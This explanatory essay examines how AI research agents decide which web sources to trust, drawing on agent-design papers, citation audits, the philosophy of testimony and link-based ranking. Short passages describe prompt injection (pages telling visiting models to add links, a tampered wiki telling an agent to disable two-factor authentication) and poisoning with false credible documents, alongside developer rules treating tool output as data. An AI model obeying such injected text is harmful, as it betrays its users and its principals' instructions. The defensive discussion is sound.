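# How AI research agents should decide which sources to trust

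## What does an AI research agent decide when it trusts a source?

An AI research agent is a program that takes a question, searches the web, reads some of what it finds and writes a report with citations. It is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to produce text. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents, usually under the name "deep research". *DeepTRACE*, an audit of these products by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), distinguishes them from ordinary AI search tools, which summarise what they retrieve. A research agent reasons through many steps before it writes, and its report often looks like a paper by a human researcher.

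Nearly everything in an AI research agent's report rests on testimony, meaning claims the agent accepts because someone states them. The agent has not measured the air or counted the votes itself. Here, a source is whoever makes the claim, whether a publisher, an institution, an author or an account. A source is different from a page, since one page can include claims from several sources, as when a newspaper prints a ministry's figures next to a critic's. Saying that an agent trusts a source means that the source's word changes what the agent opens, states as fact and cites, and implies nothing about an inner life.

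### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether a city's congestion charge has made its air cleaner. The agent first splits this into smaller questions: what roadside monitors recorded before and after the charge, what else changed in those years, and who has studied the effect. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit this plan, and can also restrict the search to named sites or give those sites more weight than the rest of the web. The user may therefore decide some questions of trust before the agent reads any sources.

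Then the agent searches. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), a paper on training agents to plan, each search returns ten results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. The agent uses these to decide which results to open. For the congestion charge, it might see pages from the city's transport authority, two newspapers, a motoring lobby and a university department, along with a page of tips for drivers. Choosing among them means judging sources before reading any of them. If the agent doesn't open a study, it can use at most the snippet.

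Before an agent decides whether to trust a source, a search engine has already selected which sources it sees. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users of four chat platforms. Everyday chat search is shallower than deep research, but both depend on what a search engine returns, and the engines differed a great deal. Reddit and YouTube led the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but neither site appeared in Claude's. ChatGPT received about 43 URLs per question on average, and Claude about 17.

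*MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent for independent research groups. In a longer run, the agent retrieves roughly 100 candidate pages and reads 25 to 30 in full, making about 35 calls to the language model. Its designers set the screening step to err toward keeping a page, and the program logs each page it discards and the reason. This is a sensible precaution because the agent can still notice a poor page when reading it, but usually can't find out that it discarded a good one.

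The model that plans and writes often receives a summary of a page instead of the page itself. DeepPlanner's browsing tool summarizes the parts of a page relevant to the query. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent designs, describes two other systems, DeepResearcher and WebThinker, in which a helper model condenses pages for the main one. This saves space in the main model's working text, but details a person might use to judge a page, such as a sponsor's name at the foot, a missing author, or a date eight years old, reach the main model only if the summary includes them.

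The agent decides what to believe as it takes notes. It has to record "nitrogen dioxide fell by a tenth" as a finding, record it as a claim by the transport authority, or leave it out. In MuninAI, each note has fixed fields for the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation, a reference and the sub-question it answers, but no dedicated field for doubts about the source. More detail is lost as the quotation becomes a note, the note becomes a paragraph and the paragraph goes into the finished document. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system that divides the work even more. Reader agents extract evidence, an aggregator combines it into a short report on each task, and a separate writer composes the final text from those reports. Each piece of evidence keeps a tag derived from its web address, which records where the claim came from but not how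 good the source was.

When two sources disagree, the agent has to decide whether to side with one, report both or say that the matter is open. For example, the transport authority might credit the charge with the fall, while the university group finds no fall beyond what newer engines would have caused anyway. Agents often present only one side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put debate questions to several products and called an answer one-sided if it contained no statement supporting one of the two positions. A little over half of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were about 95% of those from Copilot's. The wording of the questions favored one side, so some of these answers may reflect agreement with the user rather than a judgment about the sources.

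An agent also decides which sources to cite, which is separate from deciding which to believe. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited about 13% of the addresses its searches returned, DeepSeek 34% and Grok under 2%. The cited pages came from sites that ranked higher on Tranco than the search results as a whole. Amani and colleagues call these sites more authoritative, but Tranco measures popularity. They also found many claims that matched pages the agent had retrieved but never cited, so an answer's references can be a poor guide to which sources shaped it.

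The order of these steps varies between products, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, finds designs converging on one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesise. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, write the loop down formally. At step *t* the agent has a research state *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, which contains its plan, its evidence so far and its drafts. It picks an action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), gets an output *o*<sub>*t*</sub>, and updates:

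*s*<sub>*t*</sub> = *U*(*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

The agent then generates the report from the last state, *s*<sub>*T*</sub>, so a judgment about a source affects the report only through what it leaves in the state. If the agent accepts a claim at step 5 and doesn't record why, then at step 50 it has the claim but not the reason for accepting it.

### Claims, instructions and citations

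People use "trusting a web page" for several things that need separate treatment.

One is accepting what a source claims. This is a matter of degree, and it is the subject of the chapters that follow.

An agent can also trust a source by obeying instructions on the page. A page can contain text addressed to any language model that visits, such as a demand to add a certain link to the answer. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent should not obey such text, and the main developers agree. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of instructions, which the model ranks by authority. Web pages are not on that list. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), anything a tool returns has no authority by default, and the model must treat instructions inside it as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets the same rule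 for Claude. It also asks Claude to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, but that advice is about which claims to believe.

A more reliable source does not have more authority to give the agent instructions. A health ministry's page may be the best evidence available on vaccine doses, but the agent still should not follow an instruction on that page to forward the user's email. The user can give a page some authority, for instance by asking the agent to follow the procedures on a company's internal wiki. OpenAI uses this case to show that such authority is limited. In its example, someone has tampered with the wiki so that its instructions include switching off two-factor authentication, and the agent should stop and ask.

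An agent that resists every prompt injection can still accept false claims. Zhu and colleagues gave agents false but credible-looking documents that contained no commands. A single such document raised the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%, averaged over six combinations of software and model.

A third matter is whether an answer cites its sources correctly. DeepTRACE checks this with two grids, each with a row for every statement in the answer and a column for every source. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the second marks which sources support it. Comparing the grids exposes citations that don't support their statements. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the products. Neither grid measures whether a source is right, so if an agent copies a false figure from the motoring lobby's page and cites that page, the citation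 counts as accurate. A true statement can also have an inaccurate citation, such as one to a page that never mentions the subject.

### How the agent's position differs from a reader's

People also choose what to open and whom to believe when they look something up, but an agent does it faster and for far more people. According to *MuninAI*, a run takes several minutes. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its product as drawing on hundreds of online sources for one report. A user who receives the report is unlikely to check that many publishers one by one.

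A model's errors about sources can also affect more people than a single reader's. If a model overrates a newspaper, everyone who asks it a related question is liable to get the same error, whereas a reader who overrates the newspaper misinforms only themselves and may be corrected by a friend with other reading habits. Asking a second model may not help much. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve models pairs of news stories, papers and products with the same content under different source names, and asked which was better. Several models consistently favoured some names over others. Where the preferences were strong, the models' rankings of sources were also strongly correlated with each other, possibly because the models had learned from much the same web pages.

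So an agent has preferences among publishers that nobody deliberately gave it. Khan and colleagues tested mostly small models that are now dated, but the evidence so far suggests that the effect has not faded in newer ones. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, several of them from 2026, run real searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a site the model favored and the better one from a site it disfavored, and the model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). With the sites reversed, the figure was 2%. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences.

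An agent should prefer some sources to others, and a shopping site's name may carry information about delivery or returns that the listed requirements omit. But nobody has checked these particular preferences against the sources' records.

Finally, some people have reasons to tailor what they publish to agents. Website owners have long tailored pages to search engines, and this affects which pages agents find. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's engineers, whose human testers noticed that early versions of their research agent consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding rules about source quality to the agent's instructions helped. A company that wants agents to recommend its products also has a reason to tailor its pages to them, and an attacker can plant false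 pages for agents to find.

### What a single report is worth

When an AI research agent trusts a source, it decides how much the source's report of a claim should raise the probability of that claim. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose that, before reading anything, the agent gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that the congestion charge cut roadside nitrogen dioxide by at least a tenth. It then finds a source that reports the claim. This source reports claims of this kind 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false.

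likelihood ratio = 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. The source reports 16 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones, so half of its 32 reports are true.

A source's reliability is how often its claims of a given kind are true. Here it is 50%, so a reported claim has a 50% chance of being true, not 80%. Reliability depends on what the source reports about. The same source's reports would be true 80% of the time for claims that start at even odds, but only about 4% of the time for claims that start with a 1% chance of being true. The likelihood ratio is 4 in every case, so it is the better measure of what the report itself adds.

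Both percentages matter. A press office that would announce a success 80% of the time whether or not there had been one has a ratio of 1, so its announcement shouldn't change anyone's estimate. A cautious statistics office might report only 20% of true claims, but if it reports just 1% of false ones, its ratio is 20, and a report from it would raise the probability of the congestion charge claim from 20% to 83%.

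An agent can't see the 80 and the 20, so it has to estimate them. Four approaches to trusting sources base that estimate on different evidence. An agent can go by the publisher's reputation and weight each report accordingly. It can read laterally, which means leaving the page to check other sites for information about who is behind it. When several sources agree, it can check whether they reached the claim independently or took it from one another. Or it can assess how reliably a source produces true claims. Reliabilism, a school in the theory of knowledge, applies the same test to the processes that form our beliefs.

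## What makes trust in a source justified?

To estimate how often a transport authority's claims are true, an agent usually has to rely on more testimony, such as an auditor's report or a newspaper's list of corrections. It would then have to estimate how reliable the auditor and the newspaper are too. Philosophers have worked on this regress for nearly three centuries, mostly with human hearers in mind. Few of them doubt that people learn from testimony. David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers disagree about what entitles someone to believe a speaker. They call a belief justified when the person who holds it is entitled to it. A justified belief can still be false, for example when it comes from a normally careful friend who made a mistake.

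### Reasons first, or trust by default

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces reductionism back to Hume. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no unanswered defeater, meaning information that removes the justification for a belief, such as evidence that the speaker is biased. The view is called reductionism because it reduces justification by testimony to perception, memory and inference. A hearer perceives what someone said, remembers that such statements have usually turned out true, and infers that this one is true.

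Global reductionists ask for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody can gather those reasons. Anyone who checks Alice's word by asking Bill must then check Bill's by asking Carly, and either comes back to Alice or never stops. Checking the facts in person would take more time than anyone has. Elizabeth Fricker objected that testimony is too mixed a category to have a single level of reliability, since people describe their own taste in music far more accurately than they describe politics.

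Fricker's own version is local, meaning that the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Long acquaintance can supply them. But a traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Small children also seem justified in believing their parents, though they have had no time to check their parents' record. Some critics add that people are bad at spotting false testimony, so few hearers would meet Fricker's standard.

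Anti-reductionists such as Thomas Reid, Coady and Tyler Burge do not require positive reasons for trusting testimony. In Burge's version, quoted in Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a person may accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Reid compared testimony with eyesight, which people trust without first proving it reliable. He thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when not to believe it.

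The standard objection is that this view permits gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Jennifer Lackey's is a notebook dropped by visiting aliens, containing a report in what looks like English that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no grounds for either doubting or believing these sources. Lackey's own view combines parts of both positions. She requires that the speaker in fact be reliable and that the hearer have enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, though less than Fricker requires.

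An AI research agent can hardly meet the strict reductionist demand. Its language model learned mostly from text that other people wrote, and the pages it reads were mostly written by other people too. Goldman suggests that a child can begin to meet the demand because adults talk about the cat while the child is looking at it, which is early evidence that speakers know what they are talking about. An agent has little evidence of this kind. It can redo a sum or rerun published code, but the figures in the sum came from someone else.

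Default trust suits an agent even less. Reid's defence of it depends on a human disposition to tell the truth, but content farms and pages planted by attackers don't come from that disposition. Fricker's anonymous blogger is the kind of source that ordinarily appears in an agent's search results. Default trust also fails when sources conflict, which is when an agent most needs help. As Goldman points out, a hearer may have a default right to believe each of two speakers, but can't be right to believe both if they contradict each other. Lackey's two requirements are a better model for an agent, which needs sources that are in fact reliable and some reason to rely on them.

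### Process reliabilism

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) gives the best-known account of what reliability contributes to justification. Goldman observed that the ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while those they regard as good, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, mostly lead to truth. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, a view now known as process reliabilism. Justification comes in degrees on this view. For example, someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance. Goldman did not require a process to be perfectly reliable, and he set no exact threshold for how reliable it must be.

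Goldman defined a process as a procedure that turns inputs into outputs. He meant a type of procedure rather than a single event, because only a type can produce truths 80% of the time. Some processes, such as reasoning, take existing beliefs as inputs, and no reasoning can turn false premises into dependable conclusions. Goldman required only conditional reliability of these processes, meaning that their outputs are mostly true when their inputs are. A research agent's summarising, note-taking and drafting steps are all processes of this kind.

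In a footnote, Goldman conceded that a long series of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole, although his theory would still count its result as justified. He left this unresolved because he wanted to capture the ordinary notion of justification, which is vague. Someone building an agent has to account for the number of steps, because if a claim passes through five steps and each independently preserves its truth 95% of the time, a true claim survives all five only 77% of the time.

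The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. A person who once had excellent evidence for a claim but has forgotten it can still be justified in believing the claim. An agent that had a good reason for accepting a claim but kept only the claim is in the same position. The claim may be sound, but neither the agent nor its user can check whether it is.

Even Goldman didn't think reliability alone was enough. He imagined that Jones's parents tell him a false but convincing story that his memories of being seven are nearly all mistaken. The memories are accurate, but Jones has good reason to distrust them, and Goldman judged that he isn't justified in continuing to believe them. He therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. He had in mind thinking through evidence the believer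 already has, and he denied that believers must always gather more. An agent that ignores a retraction notice in its notes therefore fails this condition, but an agent that never looked for one may meet it. This seems too lenient for a program that can search again in a second or two.

Goldman also restricted the process, "with some hesitation", to what happens inside the believer's head. Sanford Goldberg, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, removed that restriction for testimony. In his example, Wilma has known Fred for years as a reliable speaker, and Fred tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first version, Fred knows this. In the second, he makes it up, for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Wilma listens equally well and forms a true belief in both versions, but she seems to know where Barney was only in the first.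 Goldberg concluded that the process behind her belief has to include how Fred came to say what he said.

On Goldberg's account, the process begins well before an agent reads a web page. A figure for roadside nitrogen dioxide passes from a monitor through an analyst, a press officer and perhaps a journalist before the agent sees it. If the analyst misplaced a decimal point, careful reading later will not make the figure reliable.

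### The clairvoyant and the lucky agent

Laurence BonJour's well-known objection to reliabilism concerns a man named Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. The power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, though he has no other evidence about where the President is. Because the belief comes from a reliable process, simple reliabilism counts it as justified. BonJour thought Norman was being irresponsible, since from his own point of view he had no reason to think the belief was true.

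The teaching notes *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour* describe a related case in which a woman named Samantha ignores evidence that the President is somewhere else. Goldman's extra condition explains why Samantha's belief is unjustified, since she would give it up if she used the evidence she has, but it doesn't explain Norman's case, because he has no contrary evidence to ignore. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that all earlier reliabilist replies fail, and proposes that a believer like Norman has a higher-order defeater, which is a reason to doubt how the belief arose. Others reject BonJour's premise. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that it relies on a highly questionable view of what responsible believing requires.

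An agent can easily be in Norman's position. Suppose it prefers one newspaper because the paper's name was common in its training text, and the paper happens to be very careful. The claims the agent takes from that paper are mostly true, but the paper's accuracy doesn't explain the preference. David Barnett describes a clearer case. Rebecca, who is reliable, tells a driver that one motorway is congested. Umar, who is unreliable, says that another is clear. The driver has no reason to trust one over the other. On some versions of reliabilism, the driver is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which critics find very hard to accept.

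The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, which concerns getting the truth in situations close to the present one, from global reliability, which concerns how a method does across many of its uses. The lucky agent's trust in its newspaper is locally reliable, but its method of favouring familiar names would also lead it to favour a careless paper with an equally familiar name. In the product and hotel searches that Song and colleagues ran, for example, models often chose the worse item when it came from a favoured site.

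So BonJour's objection matters in practice, whatever its philosophical merits. Two agents might rely on the same good newspaper, one out of habit and the other because it has checked the paper's past claims against later facts. Their reports may be identical this year. But if a new owner dismisses the fact-checkers, only the second agent has a way to detect a drop in accuracy, because it can keep checking the paper's claims.

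### The generality problem

Whether the lucky agent's method is reliable depends on how one describes it. The same event can be described as "trusting this newspaper", which is a reliable process, or as "trusting familiar names", which may not be. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that this difficulty is fatal to process reliabilism.

Their example is Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple nearby. The process that produced her belief can be described as vision, as classifying trees by leaf shape, or as identifying trees behind a solid obstruction, the window. Vision is fairly reliable, and judging maples by their leaves is more so. Identifying trees behind solid obstructions is generally unreliable, because most obstructions are opaque. Every process belongs to countless types like these,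 so until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory can't be used to determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be principled, rather than chosen case by case to fit the verdict one already favours. It must classify beliefs plausibly. It must also stay true to the spirit of reliabilism, so it cannot sort processes into "based on adequate evidence" and "based on inadequate evidence", because that assumes the judgment the theory should explain.

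They find that every candidate fails:

- Common-sense types are too broad. A quick glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden but not to count its leaves.
- Scientific types overlap, since one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process all at once.
- The narrowest possible type, which covers only events that match in every causal detail, does give a single answer, but then every event of that type ends in the same belief. If the belief is a mathematical truth, the type is perfectly reliable, however foolish the reasoning.
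- Context sometimes settles the matter, as when a driver lists three ways to start an old car and then calls one of them reliable. Most talk about knowledge has no such list behind it.

Goldman had noticed the problem in 1979. He suggested that the relevant processes must be neutral about content, to exclude rules such as believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, that rule would be perfectly reliable, but Goldman did not think it would justify anyone's beliefs. A rule for trusting a named website has the same form, so his suggestion would exclude most of what an agent needs to evaluate.

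Anyone who scores sources also has to choose a level of generality. Suppose a newspaper's transport reporter writes that the congestion charge cut nitrogen dioxide, and an agent has an archive of the paper's past claims, each checked against later evidence.

| Whose record counts? | Claims that proved true | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole website | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% |
| The transport desk | 160 of 200 | 80% |
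| The author, on all topics | 57 of 60 | 95% |
| The author, on air pollution | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Suppose the agent states a claim as fact whenever the score is at least 85%. It will state the article's claim as fact if it uses the website's record or the author's overall record, but not if it uses either of the other two, even though the article is the same in every row.

The narrowest record is the most relevant but also the least certain. An author who is right 90% of the time would still get three or fewer right in about 8% of samples of five claims. Narrowing the category further, to this author's claims about this charge, might leave only the claim the agent is trying to check.

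A statistician would combine the levels. The agent could count a broad record as ten checked claims, then add the five on air pollution. Starting from the website's 90%, that gives (9 + 3) ÷ 15, or 80%. Starting from the desk's record gives 73%, and from the author's overall record 83%. These scores are much closer together, and all fall below the threshold. But someone still has to choose how many claims a broad record counts for. If the website's record counted for fifty, the score would be 87% and the agent would state the claim as fact.

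According to PhilArchive's summary of the debate, philosophers haven't yet settled whether any existing proposal solves the generality problem. Bishop argues that some version of the problem afflicts every plausible theory of justification. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats the problem as partly an empirical question about how often people agree in their judgments of reliability.

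A designer has an easier task than a reliabilist, because the designer only needs categories of sources that predict accuracy well, not the one type that makes a belief justified. The designer can compare broader and narrower categories on claims whose answers are known. Conee and Feldman's conditions are still good rules for that comparison. The designer should choose the categories before seeing the results, test them on claims that weren't used to set the scores, and avoid categories such as "quality journalism" that assume a source is reliable.

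### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Few agents have an archive like that. More often an agent finds two apparent experts who disagree and has no score for either. In a 2001 paper, Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between them. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field, more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions in it. A novice has no opinions in the field solid enough to test the experts against. An agent is often less of a novice, because it can follow technical arguments that most readers can't, but it has rarely seen the underlying data. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

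The first kind of evidence is the experts' arguments. Sometimes a novice can assess the premises and see that they support the conclusion. More often the novice can't assess the premises and has to judge by how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman warns against judging by speed and polish, because a coached witness can also display them. An agent gathers this kind of evidence by reading the page and its critics' replies, and it should be at least as wary of polish, because anyone can now generate fluent text.

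Another reason to trust a source is that other experts agree with it. Goldman argues that the number of experts who agree is weak evidence by itself when they depend on one another, though other philosophers have contested this. To use agreement in practice, an agent can test whether sources reached a claim independently.

Third-party appraisals include degrees, professional accreditation, ratings, publisher reputation and domain authority (the standing assigned to a whole website). Much of what an agent finds through lateral reading is also third-party appraisal. These appraisals are themselves testimony, so the agent needs a reason to trust them too, and the regress returns.

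Philosophers also disagree about how much an acknowledged authority's word should count. Linda Zagzebski holds that it replaces the hearer's other reasons on the question. Lackey replies that this would justify believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the authority's word is a strong reason to weigh along with the others. An agent that uses a likelihood ratio weighs it in the same way, so other evidence can outweigh the word of an institution that has been captured.

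Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover, and lateral reading is the obvious way to look for them. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

A rough calculation shows how much sponsorship could matter. Suppose that half the drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion, that both groups studied similar drugs, and that neither group reached an unfavourable conclusion about a drug that didn't deserve one. Then 24% of the drugs that deserved an unfavourable conclusion avoided one in nonprofit-sponsored analyses, compared with 90% in company-sponsored ones. The likelihood ratio in a drug's favour when it avoids an unfavourable conclusion is therefore 1 ÷ 0.24, or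 about 4.2, if a nonprofit sponsored the analysis, and 1 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.1, if a company did. If companies mostly paid for analyses of their better drugs, the real gap would be smaller. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts the novice might consult share it too.

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. A novice who lacks the expertise to judge an answer when it is given may still be able to check it later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day everyone there will know. Likewise, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see whether the repair worked.

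This gives a way out of the regress. Once novices have verified a few experts by their results, they have grounds for trusting the people those experts train or recommend. Scoring sources by their reliability relies on the same idea, and agents can do it for forecasts, election counts and preliminary statistics that are later revised. It works less well for causal claims, because no later observation will show everyone whether the congestion charge, rather than newer engines, cleaned the air.

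### Can the theory apply to a system without beliefs?

Goldman's theory is about beliefs, and whether language models have any is an open question. Much of the theory applies even if they don't. The processes he describes are procedures that turn inputs into outputs, so a designer can replace "belief" with "statement in the report" and ask how often such statements are true. Goldman also allowed "justified" to be used where no belief exists yet, as when an adviser tells an undecided person that they would be justified in believing something. The user of a research agent is often in the same position as that person.

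The user can also learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what it says. Lackey's example is Stella, a creationist who teaches her pupils about human evolution from sound textbooks. The pupils seem to gain knowledge from her. If Lackey is right, an agent without beliefs could pass on knowledge too, provided its statements are reliable. Philosophers who hold the assurance view would find this harder to accept, because they think a hearer's justification comes partly from the speaker's personal guarantee, which requires the speaker to have intentions towards the hearer.

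Researchers can measure a model's confidence without deciding whether it amounts to belief. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested 2024 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o against the standards of Bayesian epistemology. On that view, evidence should raise or lower a degree of belief according to its strength. They asked the models questions with and without evidence and compared confidence and accuracy. In the main tests, the models gave their confidence as a number.

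On science questions, good evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence from 85% to 94% and its accuracy from 67% to 84%. False evidence lowered its accuracy to 57% but left its confidence almost unchanged, at 83%. On school mathematics problems, false reasoning raised the same model's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o did better, and of the two models, only GPT-4o became significantly less confident in response to false evidence.

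Both models handled irrelevant and contradictory evidence badly. Irrelevant passages should have made no difference, but they lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on the science questions to 71%. When the researchers mixed correct evidence with sentences that contradicted it, the model's confidence should have fallen, but it was 94.5%, as high as with the correct evidence alone. Its accuracy also held up, so it was finding the right answer in the mixture. But an agent that is equally confident whether or not its evidence conflicts can't use that confidence to warn a user about a dispute.

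In another test, Kim and colleagues varied the source of the evidence. For each science question, they prepared one piece of evidence from a reputable authority and another from an anonymous post or a private individual, both containing the correct answer. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from the authority, but they answered more accurately when it came from the other source. The researchers ran similar comparisons for detail, recency and experimental support, and across all four, stated confidence rose with stronger evidence by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.015). The probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer did not reliably rise with the strength of the evidence, and in GPT-4o it did not track the credibility of the source.

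So an authoritative name can make a model express more confidence without making its answers better. Because the anonymous evidence was always correct too, the experiment can't show whether the models gave authority too much or too little weight for use on the open web, where anonymous posts are often wrong. Judging that requires knowing how often each kind of source is right.

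## How far can a publisher's reputation guide an agent?

To know how often a publisher is right, an agent would need a record of the publisher's past claims, which it seldom has. It usually relies instead on reputation, meaning what other people think of the publisher. The agent gets some of this information from written scores and rules, and the rest from what its language model learned in training.

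### Counting links

Google's founders published PageRank, the best-known way of turning reputation into a number, in 1998. PageRank treats a link from one page to another as a recommendation, and a recommendation counts for more when the page making it has a high score too. To get round the circularity, imagine a reader who wanders the web at random. At each step this reader follows a random link from the current page with probability 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there. For a web of *N* pages,

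PR(*p*) = 0.15/*N* + 0.85 × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*.

Suppose a web has five sites, each a single page. The newspaper links to the transport authority and the university department. The authority links to the newspaper, and the department links to the authority. A driving-tips site and another site with the same owner link only to each other.

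Every site starts with a score of 0.2. In the first round, the authority receives half of the newspaper's score and all of the university's, so its new score is 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.285. The university receives only the other half of the newspaper's score, so its new score is 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.115. After enough rounds, the scores settle at the values in the PageRank column.

| Site | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank if the newspaper also links to the tips site |
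|---|---|---|---|
| Transport authority | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Newspaper | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| University department | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Tips for drivers | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Tips owner's other site | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |

The tips site and its partner outrank the university even though nobody else links to them, because each passes its score back to the other. Researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed TrustRank in 2004 to counter this kind of manipulation. People check a small set of sites by hand, and the imaginary reader jumps back only to those sites instead of to random pages. A site can score only if a chain of links leads to it from a checked one. If the university is the only checked site, the tips site and its partner drop to zero.

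Now suppose the newspaper sells the tips site a link. The tips site's TrustRank rises from zero to the newspaper's level. A link from a real newspaper would raise it far less, because the newspaper has thousands of links and each passes on very little trust. But a link counts as a recommendation whatever the reason for it, and people often link to sites because the sites are popular. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) found that 14 of the 15 gossip sites they checked were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank.

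Google stopped publishing PageRank scores in 2016, according to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). An agent therefore sees this kind of reputation mostly through the order of search results.

### Ratings and site types

Some organisations pay people to rate publishers. NewsGuard, a company, has journalists score news sites from 0 to 100. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, its nine criteria include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and a score below 60 marks the site as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website, rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale where higher is worse, and 7 or more means "low" or "very low". Researchers also use such scores. *Large Language Models Require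 Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used NewsGuard's to grade the sources that models cite when they search the web.

NewsGuard's scores partly measure a publisher's practices, such as whether it corrects errors promptly and names its owners. A newspaper can do both and still get a story wrong, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of the site's claims are true.

A cruder rule is to judge a site by the ending of its web address. Only American government bodies can register a .gov address, and .edu addresses are for accredited American colleges, whereas anyone can have a .org. The rule is free and needs no rating organisation, but it covers few pages. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on contested questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. In the set they used to test one model, 527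 items came from .com addresses, 59 from .gov and 57 from .edu.

The ending of a web address can identify the kind of publisher but not the publisher's interests. The transport authority has an official website, but it also runs the congestion charge and so has an interest in it. A university's website can host a research group's results or a student's coursework. Models seem to rank sources by kind of publisher without being instructed to, since those in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) ranked government sources above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals.

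### Scoring sites by their facts

Dong and colleagues, who worked at Google, proposed scoring sites by accuracy instead. They defined a site's accuracy as the probability that the value it gives for a fact is correct. Their software reduced web pages to three-part statements such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Nobody could look up billions of these, so the method estimates the truth of the statements and the accuracy of the sites together:

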